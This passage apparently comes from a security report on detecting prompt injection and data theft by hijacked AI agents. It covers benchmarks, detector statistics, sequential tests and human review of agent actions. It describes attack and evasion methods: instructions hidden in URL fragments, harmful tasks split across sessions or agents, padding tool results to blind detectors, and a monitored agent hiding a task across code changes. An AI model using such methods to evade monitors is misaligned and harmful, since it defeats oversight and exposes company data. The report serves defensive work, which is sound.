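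Some injections produce none of these events. Microsoft's March 2026 guidance on prompt abuse describes a finance analyst who clicks a link to a trusted news site and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise the article. The attacker has put instructions after the # sign in the link. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, but the tool adds the whole address to its prompt, and the summary is misleadingly negative. The tool opens no sensitive file and sends no message, so the rule has no events to join. A classifier would also miss the attack if it examined the article but not the address.

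Microsoft's guidance recommends finding out which AI tools employees use, monitoring prompts, restricting access, investigating by correlating AI activity with outside addresses and file access, and continuing to review the tools and train staff. It also suggests removing hidden parts of addresses before they reach the model, which would stop this attack more reliably than any alert.

A log rule can't raise an alert until the records arrive. Records typically take 60 to 90 minutes to appear in Microsoft's audit log, so even the probing alert would come long after the theft. A gateway that applied the same rule to live tool calls could raise the alert at the third refusal.

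### Resisting an attack and noticing one

Detecting a prompt injection means flagging the injected text or its effects, whether or not the model follows that text. Vendors often cite a model's resistance to injection, meaning that it doesn't follow the injected text, as if it were detection.

| | The detector flags it | The detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the text | No harm, and the company has a warning | No harm, but the attacker can keep trying |
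| The model follows the text | Harm, with a chance to limit it | Harm that nobody is looking for |

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* shows that assistants can resist an injection without reporting it. In a deliberately easy test in June 2026, the site put a hidden instruction on a web page and gave the address to twelve consumer assistants. One assistant obeyed the instruction, and only three warned the user. Most of those that resisted did not mention the instruction, so a company relying on them would not have known about the attempt.

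Users are also poor at detecting prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that people tend to see only an agent's final response, which can look normal after a harmful action. The study is the source of the 272,000 attacks that Muruaga cites. Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran the competition, counted an attack as successful only if it caused a harmful action and stayed hidden from the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts.

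Most recent large tests measure how well models resist prompt injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks are designed to steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes to systems. Across the original 21 models, 34.9% of attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
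|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |

The differences among the most resistant models are uncertain because the margins of error for the two Gemini models overlap. The larger differences are too big to be chance, and later versions aren't always more resistant. Grok improved greatly between 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3 did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 31.4%. A firm that changes its agents' model should therefore test resistance again.

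PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and promotes the benchmark partly on the attacks' high success rates against leading models, so it has reason to choose attacks that work, and the absolute figures depend heavily on that choice. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), another vendor's test, ran eight leading models through 147 hostile office scenarios and found that each failed in most of them. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) tests 14 models with attacks that adapt and a method that isolates individual variables. That should help to explain why an agent follows injected instructions, but it still doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the attack.

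Resistance and detection are most valuable together. If each of an attacker's emails has a 2.4% chance of misleading the firm's agents, the chance that at least one of 100 emails works is 91%. Adding a detector that catches 80% of attempts lowers the chance of an unnoticed success to 0.48% per email, or 38% over 100 emails sent at once. This assumes that whether the detector misses an email is independent of whether the email misleads the agents.

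If the attacker sends the emails one at a time, and the firm blocks the attacker for good after the first detection, the chance of a success before that detection is much smaller:

0.0048 ÷ (0.80 + 0.0048) ≈ 0.6%

This is the strongest argument for detecting failed attempts, but it generously assumes that the firm will act before the next email arrives and recognise the same attacker behind a new address. The detector is also probably more likely to miss attacks that fool the model, because text that reads like a normal request can fool both. Evaluations could measure this by reporting recall separately for successful attacks.

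### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often train models and detectors on attacks that automated tools discover. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a large collection of these attacks can consist mostly of repetition.

They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained the models on each tool's attacks and tested them on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack that the models hadn't seen. The table shows how many tasks the most successful kind of attack hijacked.

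| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good outcomes | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded for good outcomes | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, trained to copy correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to copy correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The rates therefore describe performance on known weak spots rather than on typical work.

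Measuring the variety of attacks better supports the explanation. He and colleagues used a language model to describe the technique behind each attack, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score stopped improving at about 0.20, and PISmith's soon stagnated or declined. The tools had rules to encourage variety, but the rules compared only wording, so a tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) also notes this problem with RL-Hammer and reports the variety of techniques as a separate result.

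PIPETTE, the team's own system, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and reached a score of about 0.60. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. After training, the Qwen model completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't become safer by refusing harmless tasks.

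The experiment concerns resistance, but the lesson probably applies to classifiers too, since they also learn from examples. A vendor's claim to have trained a detector on a million attacks means little unless the vendor also says how many different techniques those attacks used. PIGuard did not benefit from attack instructions it had already seen, which suggests the same lesson.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of the published defences they tested.

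### When a company could rely on detection

Detection now works well enough to filter out common attacks, warn of persistent attackers and help analysts find other copies of an injected text. It can also raise the priority of a session that is already suspicious. The example firm should probably run a phrase filter on everything, check outside content with a classifier trained on tool results, and apply the log rule to sessions that touch sensitive data.

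An enterprise shouldn't treat a detector as a reason to give an agent more access. A filter that discards a suspicious email also discards whatever the employee needed from it.

A company could reasonably rely on a detector that had passed a much harder test than those above. Suppose the example firm's analysts can review 20 false alerts a day. With a million reads a day, the false-positive rate could be at most 0.002%, 500 times lower than the rate at which Liu measured recall. To show this with 95% confidence, the firm would have to run the detector on about 150,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. Its agents read that many in under four hours, and analysts would have to check only those the detector flagged.

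Recall is harder to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, because new attacks can succeed after developers have dealt with the known ones. To test recall this way, the firm would hire attackers who know the detector, can see its decisions and may rewrite each attack hundreds of times. They would try a wide range of techniques, including requests that look like ordinary business. The firm would count only attacks that make the unprotected agent do harm.

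If the detector caught all of 300 such attacks at the threshold the firm had set beforehand, its miss rate on attacks of that kind would be below about 1%. That would justify relying on it for the agents and data in the test. Neither Liu nor Shire and Kim tested detectors against attackers like these. The firm would have to repeat the test when it added tools or changed models, since Prismor's recall fell from 72.2% to 15.2% when it was moved from one simulated workplace to another.

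## Can many ordinary accesses be recognised as one theft?

A company that fails to detect an injected instruction may still notice the theft that follows. Stealing a useful amount of data often takes many reads, and an agent with broad access can make all of them without breaking a rule, so each read is at most weak evidence of theft. Software can combine these weak signals, but it also combines harmless coincidences, which are common in a large company.

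### Alarms on single reads

Axelsson (2000) explained why judging events one at a time works badly when attacks are rare. Axelsson imagined a system that produces a million audit records a day, which happens to match the example firm's daily reads. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Bayes' theorem gives the precision of an alarm:

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

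Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Even with perfect recall, only two-thirds of alarms are real when the false-positive rate is one in 100,000. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that avoiding false alarms matters more to a detector's performance than recognising intrusions.

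Suppose an attacker has compromised one of the firm's 1,000 agents and is using it to look for documents to steal. The firm flags every read outside an agent's usual project. Such reads make up 1% of a normal agent's reads and 4% of the compromised agent's. Both the firm and these rates are invented.

999 normal agents × 1,000 reads × 1% = 9,990 false alarms a day

1 compromised agent × 1,000 reads × 4% = 40 true alarms a day

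The precision is 0.4%. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigations, found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. At that pace, the firm would need more than 200 full-time analysts to check these alarms.

Tests of real detectors show the same problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared eleven kinds of detection system on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Rules that matched single events found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1% of the attacks.

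Detectors that judge whole sessions can still raise mostly false alarms. If attackers had hijacked one session in 1,000, only 0.4% of the alarms from one detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would be correct. That precision is no better than that of the firm's alarm on single reads.

### Counting by agent and day

The firm could instead count each agent's flagged reads over a day and raise an alarm at 30. A normal agent averages 10 and the compromised agent averages 40. If reads are independent, meaning that one unusual read doesn't make the next more likely, a normal agent would reach 30 about once in five million days, so all 999 normal agents together would cause about one false alarm every 13 years. The compromised agent would reach 30 on about 96% of days.

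Pooling works, even though the signal is no better, because chance variation grows more slowly than the difference between the agents. Over 1,000 reads, a normal agent's count of flagged reads typically varies by about three in either direction, while the compromised agent makes 30 extra.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond to signals that a computer user may be a hacker. When few users are hackers, responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

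### A running score

Because a daily count ends at an arbitrary time, a theft that starts in the evening may span two days and reach the threshold on neither. A running score avoids this by updating the evidence after every read.

For each read, the firm calculates how much more likely the observation would be if the agent were compromised. A flagged read is four times as likely (0.04 ÷ 0.01). Any other read is slightly less likely (0.96 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.97). If the reads are independent, the firm can multiply these ratios together to get the likelihood ratio for the whole series. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so after n reads, k of them flagged, the score is:

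S = k × ln 4 + (n − k) × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 1.386k − 0.031(n − k)

Each flagged read adds 1.386, and it takes about 45 other reads to cancel that out.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in 1945 when to stop such a test. The firm chooses α, the chance of a false alarm, and β, the chance of missing a compromised agent. Here α is one in a million and β is 5%, which gives two limits:

- Upper limit: ln((1 − β) ÷ α) = ln 950,000 ≈ 13.76. If the score reaches this, the firm raises an alarm.
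- Lower limit: ln(β ÷ (1 − α)) ≈ −3.00. If the score falls to this, the firm treats the agent as normal and starts a new test at zero.

The compromised agent's score rises by an average of 0.04 × 1.386 − 0.96 × 0.031, or about 0.0259, per read. Dividing 13.76 by 0.0259 gives about 530 reads, or 13 hours at the agent's usual pace. The daily count would reach 30 after an average of 750 reads.

After 530 reads, the agent has made about 21 flagged reads, 16 more than a normal agent would have. The thief may therefore have stolen 16 documents by the time the alarm goes off. An alarm at that point is useful against a thief who wants the whole archive, but not against one who wants a single salary file.

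The one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm applies to each test. A normal agent's score falls to the lower limit after about 180 reads, so the firm completes roughly 5,500 tests a day and can expect about two false alarms a year. Because the test restarts, the next run may catch a theft that the last one missed.

Researchers have begun to apply this method to agents. *E-valuator* (2025) monitors an agent as it works by running a sequential test on scores from a separate verifier. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the guarantee against false alarms holds at any point in a task if the true likelihood ratio is known, but weakens when developers have to estimate the ratio from data.

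The firm would also have to estimate its rates, and a small error could cause many false alarms. If normal agents actually made 2% of their reads outside their usual project, not 1%, the running score would raise about 80 false alarms a day instead of two a year, and the daily count would raise about 20 a day. The firm should therefore measure the normal rate carefully before comparing how quickly the two methods detect a theft.

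An attacker may also control the signal a detector uses. Abbasi and colleagues found that several of their detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can increase. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut one detector's recall from 77% to 3%, although the researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still mislead an agent.

### New projects

Document reads in an office are rarely independent. When an employee joins a new project, their agent may open hundreds of unfamiliar documents in one day.

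Suppose that ten of the firm's agents start a new project each day and half of their reads are flagged, while the others average five flagged reads each. About 1% of all reads are still flagged. But each of the ten agents makes about 500 flagged reads, so all ten set off the daily alarm. The firm gets ten false alarms a day instead of one in 13 years, and only about one alarm in eleven is real. The running score would also raise an alarm on an honest agent after about 20 reads of a new project, far sooner than on the thief.

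Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect with harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks. With 2% of sessions hijacked, the detector above had a precision of 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% against the difficult ones. A vendor could make the detector look three times as precise by choosing easier harmless sessions.

The firm can explain many of these bursts with information it already has. It can update its record of an agent's usual project when the employee's assignment changes, and check whether colleagues' agents on that project read the same documents. This helps only if staff records are current and the thief doesn't time the theft to coincide with a reorganisation.

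A more general approach is to model how each read depends on earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of events stops following its usual pattern. The paper suggests defining that pattern by what normally follows the agent's recent history. After an agent opens a new project, further reads from that project would then count as normal. The firm would need a long record of harmless work to learn these patterns, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current systems for running agents don't keep behavioural baselines across sessions.

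### Thefts spread over many agents

An attacker who has compromised 100 agents can divide the work among them. If they share the 30 extra flagged reads that the single compromised agent made in a day, each agent's daily average rises by only 0.3, from 10 to 10.3. That difference is too small to detect from one agent's daily count.

The firm has to pool the reads by something the 100 agents have in common, called the grouping key. Suppose all 30 stolen documents come from one client's contracts, and the firm has 5,000 document collections that each receive about two reads a day from agents outside the project. The client's collection would then receive about 32. An alarm set at 12 reads a day would cause about one false alarm every five months across all the collections, if the reads were independent.

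| Grouping key | Theft it can reveal | How a thief can avoid it | Harmless cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent reads widely | Use many agents | A new project |
| User | Several agents read widely for one employee | Mislead the agents of several employees | An employee covers for a colleague |
| Document collection | Many agents take from one place | Take a little from each collection | An audit or a deadline |
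| Injected source | One email or web page misleads many agents | Send different emails from different addresses | A newsletter that every agent reads |
| Destination | Many agents send data to one place | Use many addresses or a popular cloud service | A new supplier |

A thief can avoid any one of these keys, but avoiding all of them takes much more work. Some patterns are visible only to a supplier, as in the Drift thefts and the 2025 espionage campaign.

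Detection rules also group accesses by time. A thief can avoid the one-hour tests in Microsoft's playbook by using several accounts or spacing the accesses hours apart.

### The cost of trying many keys

Pooling accesses by every key at once creates many chances for false alarms. If the firm tracks 1,000 agents, 1,000 users, 5,000 collections, 10,000 sources and 10,000 destinations, each over an hour, a day and a month, it has 81,000 totals to test. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, the firm would get about eight false alarms daily. To get one every ten days, it would have to make a false alarm on each total about 80 times less likely.

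With running scores, following several groupings at once delays detection less than it might seem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the fact that a weighted sum of valid running tests is also a valid test. The firm could follow five groupings, average their likelihood ratios (not the logarithms), and raise an alarm when the average reaches a set limit. If only one grouping shows the theft, its ratio has to be five times as high as it would if the firm followed that grouping alone. This raises the limit on the ratio's logarithm by ln 5, or 1.61, and the compromised agent reaches the higher limit after about 62 more reads.

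Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, so a firm can pool events by several keys, but not by every combination of them. Pooling by agent and destination together would create ten million groups, most of them almost empty, and a theft might not leave enough events in any of them. Averaging also doesn't fix an invalid test, such as one that mistakes new projects for theft.

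Analysts face the same problem after an incident if they keep trying groupings until one looks suspicious. If they try enough, they will find one even if nobody has stolen anything. The firm should choose its grouping keys before looking at the results.

### Risk scores

Many security teams already pool signals in a simpler way called risk-based alerting, which was proposed in 2018, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). Each alert adds points to a user or machine instead of going straight to an analyst, and important machines get more points. An analyst might see a case only when three different rules have fired for the same user within a day.

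One team that adopted the method reported that its "true positive rate" rose from 7.07% to 33%. The term probably means the share of alerts that were real, in which case two-thirds were still false. Another team reported that its false-positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. Both teams chose the method, and teams that tried it without success have less reason to publish their figures.

Canale's system gives each person, device or service a risk score r between 0 and 1. When a signal of weight w arrives, the score becomes:

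new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The score halves every six hours, and the system can raise an alert when the score reaches 0.7. If signals of weight 0.3 arrive an hour apart, the fifth one pushes the score past 0.7. If they arrive once a day, the score never gets above 0.32, however long the theft goes on. In a sample of 596 alerts, *SherAgent* found that most attacks ended within four hours but a few lasted up to a month. A company therefore needs a second score that decays more slowly to detect thefts spread over days or weeks.

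The system also gives less weight to rules that fire often. In the version that Canale recommends, a signal with an initial score of s gets this weight, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day:

w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)

This reduces false alarms but can discard useful weak signals. The example firm's rule about unusual reads fires about 10,000 times a day, so each firing would keep about a thousandth of its weight. All 40 of the compromised agent's flagged reads together would give it a risk score below 0.04. The likelihood ratio preserves these weak signals because it depends on how often the rule fires for one agent compared with a normal one.

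With a limit of ten false alarms a day, combining signals found between 11 and 19 percentage points more of the simulated attacks than well-tuned rules did. It still missed large-volume thefts that appeared in only one log, so Canale had to add a baseline for each account, database table and hour, which covered 29 of 39 such thefts. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the limit on false alarms stayed the same, recall fell by half.

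### Attacks split across sessions and accounts

Research on split-up attacks is mostly about people who misuse an AI service, for example to build a phishing kit, rather than outsiders who steal from a company through its agents. The detection problem is similar because the goal isn't visible in any one session. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows how thoroughly an attacker can hide the goal. A language model split each of 253 harmful tasks into about six subtasks. The aim was for no subtask to contain both the ability to do harm and the details that made the task harmful.

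Splitting a task also makes models more likely to help. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole request came in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session.

The detector, also called Magnet, keeps a checklist for each attack and tracks every user's progress through it. Experts first list the components of an attack, such as a fake login page, a misleading email and a place to host the page. After every session, a language model marks the components the user has obtained. Each component counts only once and stays marked, so obtaining it again doesn't add to the user's progress and harmless sessions don't reduce it. The system flags the user once the checklist for any attack is complete enough.

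In a test of 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75.0%. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0%. But in another test, the attacker repeated one suspicious session 25 times, which pushed other evidence out of that detector's memory. Its recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

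Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, studied attacks closer to the example firm's problem. In one, the first session lists files, the second reads a configuration file, the third summarises the passwords in it, and the fourth sends a "report" to an outside address. The paper's benchmark contained 26 attacks. A language model then rewrote the sessions that looked suspicious on their own, keeping details such as file paths and web addresses.

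| What the detector read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | Suspicious-looking harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All the messages in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The model did no better reading everything than reading one session at a time. The logs never filled more than 15% of its context window, so lack of space wasn't the cause. The model seems to have lost a few telling details among many plausible ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that spread a hidden task across several proposed code changes. Monitors that only saw more history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

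The benchmark is small and uses models from one company. The rewriting model optimised its text only against the detector that read single sessions, so an attacker who targeted the ranking of messages might do much better against the third detector.

Both Magnet and a similar design in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) depend on a stable user account. An attacker can defeat them by changing accounts, so Isak and Dressman suggest looking for identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, devices and network addresses.

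Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group sessions by content instead:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the cluster of earlier requests that it most resembles, whoever sent them.
3. If the highest suspicion scores in a cluster add up to enough, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

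In simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the system caught 65.8% of the hidden attacks while blocking something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by only ten to one, the system caught more than 80% of attacks, at a false-positive rate of 2% to 3%.

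The improvement is real but modest, and the false-positive rate of 1.47% is far too high for the example firm, whose 10,000 daily sessions would produce about 147 false alarms. The system's advantage also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and attacks at the firm would probably be much rarer than one session in 100.

Six people who knew exactly how the system worked then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters. Brown and colleagues changed the system so that it compares each request with several related clusters, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence. Theft from a company may be somewhat easier to group than general misuse, because a thief who rewords requests still has to open the documents.

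### Harmless facts that combine into a secret

Counting and scoring rely on a theft taking many steps, but sometimes two are enough. A person can combine answers they are allowed to have to work out one they aren't, which database specialists call the inference problem.

Suppose a firm's agents are allowed to look up the total pay of any group of employees but not an individual's salary. An agent asks for the total for a team of twelve and gets $960,000. It then asks for the total without the newest member and gets $875,000. The difference, $85,000, is the newest member's salary. The agent learned it from two permitted queries, so no threshold on the number of queries would help.

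Azarafrooz's benchmark includes a longer version called a mosaic attack, in which many harmless questions together reveal a company's organisation chart or network layout. The detector that read every message missed the original version of this attack, but the one that read only the 50 highest-ranked messages caught it.

For numerical data, the firm can refuse totals for small groups and for groups that differ by only one person. Documents are harder to protect. A hotel booking, a project's code name and a calendar entry for a meeting with a bank might together reveal a planned takeover, though no permission system would mark the hotel booking as secret.

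The firm could adapt Magnet's checklists by listing its most sensitive combinations and recording which parts each recipient has received. It should track what is sent to each destination as well as what each agent reads, because 100 agents could each send one part to the same place. The list would have to be short, since 1,000 kinds of fact form about half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three. The record would also be incomplete, because a thief may already know some parts from a newspaper or an earlier theft.

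A checklist at least specifies which of the pooled facts are dangerous together. A detector such as Uber's ADR, which missed most abuse of valid permissions, wouldn't necessarily improve with data from more sessions if it couldn't identify those combinations.

### Following causes through a graph

An event graph links events that may have caused one another, whereas a grouping key collects events that have something in common. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes a graph built from Linux audit logs. Its points are programs, files and network connections, and each line is an action that moved information between two of them. The example firm's graph would connect emails, agents, documents and destinations.

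If one email misleads 100 agents, and each sends a document from a different collection to a different address, no agent, collection or destination stands out. But in the graph, all 100 thefts lead back to the same email.

The best evidence for this approach comes from human logins. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) looked for attackers moving between machines inside Dropbox. They started with more than 780 million logins over 15 months and removed those that were automatic or trivial, which left about 3.5 million.

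Flagging every login by a user to a machine they hadn't recently used would have raised more than 1,600 alerts a month. Such logins also occur when people return from holiday, take their turn on call or use a service they seldom need. After compromising one user, an intruder has to obtain someone else's credentials and reach a machine that the first user couldn't access, so Hopper looks for those two steps.

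For example, an intruder on a clerk's laptop logs in to a shared server, finds an administrator's password there and uses it to log in to the payroll machine. Both logins use valid credentials. Hopper links them because the second started on the machine where the first ended, less than 24 hours later. It raises an alert if the path clearly switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine the clerk hasn't used in the past month. When the logs fit several explanations, Hopper scores how rare the path is and reports only the rarest, up to a daily limit the company sets.

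Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. An earlier system that looked for rare single logins raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks. With the same number of false alarms as Hopper, it caught 156. One analyst spending 10 to 20 minutes on each alert could check a day's worth of Hopper's alerts in an afternoon.

These results are strong, but 326 of the attacks were simulations that the researchers added to the data, and the other was an exercise by Dropbox's own security testers. Dropbox knew of no real attacks of this kind in the period, so nearly every alert from its actual traffic was false. Nine of the 18 attacks that went undetected were missed because the company's records about its machines were wrong. In the other nine, the intruder followed routes that employees had already used on at least three days.

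Hopper can't be applied directly to agents because it relies on a switch of credentials, and a hijacked agent may use its own valid token throughout. An equivalent rule might look for a path that starts with an outsider's content and ends with sending out data that the outsider had no right to request, whether or not the reads along the way were unusual.

The firm would have to know which content led to which action. If an agent reads 100 documents before it sends a message, any of them could have prompted it. If the recipient is another agent that has received 100 such messages, its next action has 10,000 possible causes. Dropbox avoided most of this problem because few people used each machine and most went straight to the one they needed. A staff handbook that every agent reads would connect almost everything at the example firm.

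Canale's system handles such hubs by blocking risk from passing through any point with more than 150 connections. Otherwise, a signal about one person, device or service adds 40% of its weight to each neighbour. With the same signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%. However, a careful thief could use the handbook's folder to avoid detection, since risk wouldn't pass through it.

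Better tracing would remove many of the false links. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) provides 400 scenarios for testing tools that trace whether an attacker's text influenced a later action, including in another session or through another agent. The text influenced the action in only half of the scenarios, so researchers can measure false links as well as missed ones. *ChainWatch* (2026) labels each tool call with a stage of an attack and looks for suspicious progress between stages. To catch a theft by 100 agents, a system like this would first need the links between their sessions.

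### The field data that would settle it

None of these tests measured thefts by agents in a company's real traffic, and results from simulations may not apply there. Canale also ran the detection systems on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a security exercise. The systems detected the exercise's testers only once within the limit on false alarms. Those records came from a single source and lacked the tables that connect people, devices and services, so better logs might have helped. Even in simulation, the complete system found only 17% of attacks of kinds that Canale hadn't used to tune it.

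A company could start with an easy measurement from its existing logs. For each agent and day, it would count the reads outside the usual project and compare the variance of those counts with their average. If reads were independent, the variance and average would both be about 10 at the example firm. With ten agents starting new projects each day, the variance would be about 2,400. A result like that would rule out the simple threshold of 30 before anyone built an alarm around it. The company could then repeat the measurement for document collections and destinations, since counts for some keys may be much steadier than for others.

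Measuring recall would require staged thefts. Several companies could each record three months of agent activity while testers steal marked documents at times unknown to the analysts. The thefts should use 1, 10 or 100 agents and last from an hour to a month, and some should combine facts that are harmless separately. The companies would set their grouping keys and thresholds beforehand, using data from a different company, and allow ten false alarms a day. They would report how many thefts they caught and how many documents had left before each alarm.

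If a system caught 80 of 100 staged thefts of one kind, its measured recall would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that catches most thefts spread across 100 agents from one that catches only thefts by a single agent. A company with the second kind of system would still have to rely on access limits to stop a thief who had compromised many agents.

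## Block, ask a person or investigate later?

A firm that analyses its agents' data access together will often find evidence that raises the probability of a theft without proving one. The three views lead to different responses. Teams that treat agents as accounts can suspend one and revoke its credentials. Teams that assume agents will be misled prefer fixed rules that block risky actions whether or not anything looks suspicious. Teams that judge behaviour usually send the session to an analyst. A company can use any of these responses, and should choose partly by how much harm a false alarm would do.

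| Response | Effect on the agent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | None | Storage, and an analyst's time if someone investigates |
| Reduce its powers | It keeps working but can't, for example, write to outsiders until the task ends | An employee has to finish some tasks by hand |
| Hold the action | One message or payment waits for a person's answer | A delay, an interruption, and a reviewer who may be less careful next time |
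| Stop it and revoke its credentials | All its work ends | Lost work, half-finished tasks and the effort of restoring access |

### When a weak signal justifies a hold

Let p be the chance that a suspicious event is part of an attack, C the cost of a needless interruption, and L the loss that an interruption would avoid. If the firm intervenes, its expected waste is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Intervening is therefore cheaper when:

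p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If C is $50 and L is $50,000, the threshold is 50 ÷ 50,050, or about 0.1%. A 1% chance of theft is ten times that threshold, so it justifies delaying an email, although it is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

These amounts are invented. L is easy to overstate because it is only the loss that the response would prevent, which may be much less than the value of the data. For example, holding an agent's next message prevents no loss if the agent already sent the salary file in the previous one.

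A worse mistake would be to hold every read flagged by the single-read alarm from the previous section. The false holds would cost about $500,000 a day, to prevent one theft worth $50,000. The rule seems to recommend this because 40 of the roughly 10,000 daily alarms, or 0.4%, were real, which is above the threshold.

The mistake is counting the $50,000 loss forty times, once for each flagged read in the same theft. Dividing the loss among the 40 reads gives $1,250 each, which raises the threshold to about 3.8%. The alarms are well below that threshold.

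The firm should apply the rule to the whole suspected theft, for example one agent's activity over a day. With ten agents starting new projects, the daily count produced ten false alarms for each real one, and holding all ten would cost $500. A hold on the real theft might save $12,500, because the alarm comes after about three-quarters of the day's reads. The chance that an alarm is real is about 9%, still well above the 0.4% threshold that this smaller saving implies.

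### Whether people notice a bad request

Holding an action for review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad one. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask developers for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Even a perfect reviewer would approve most requests, because most are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

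The 2026 article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses a classifier in place of most requests to the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

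Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Even allowing for these limitations, human approval is still a weak safeguard, because employees who caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did would still miss about 59% of them.

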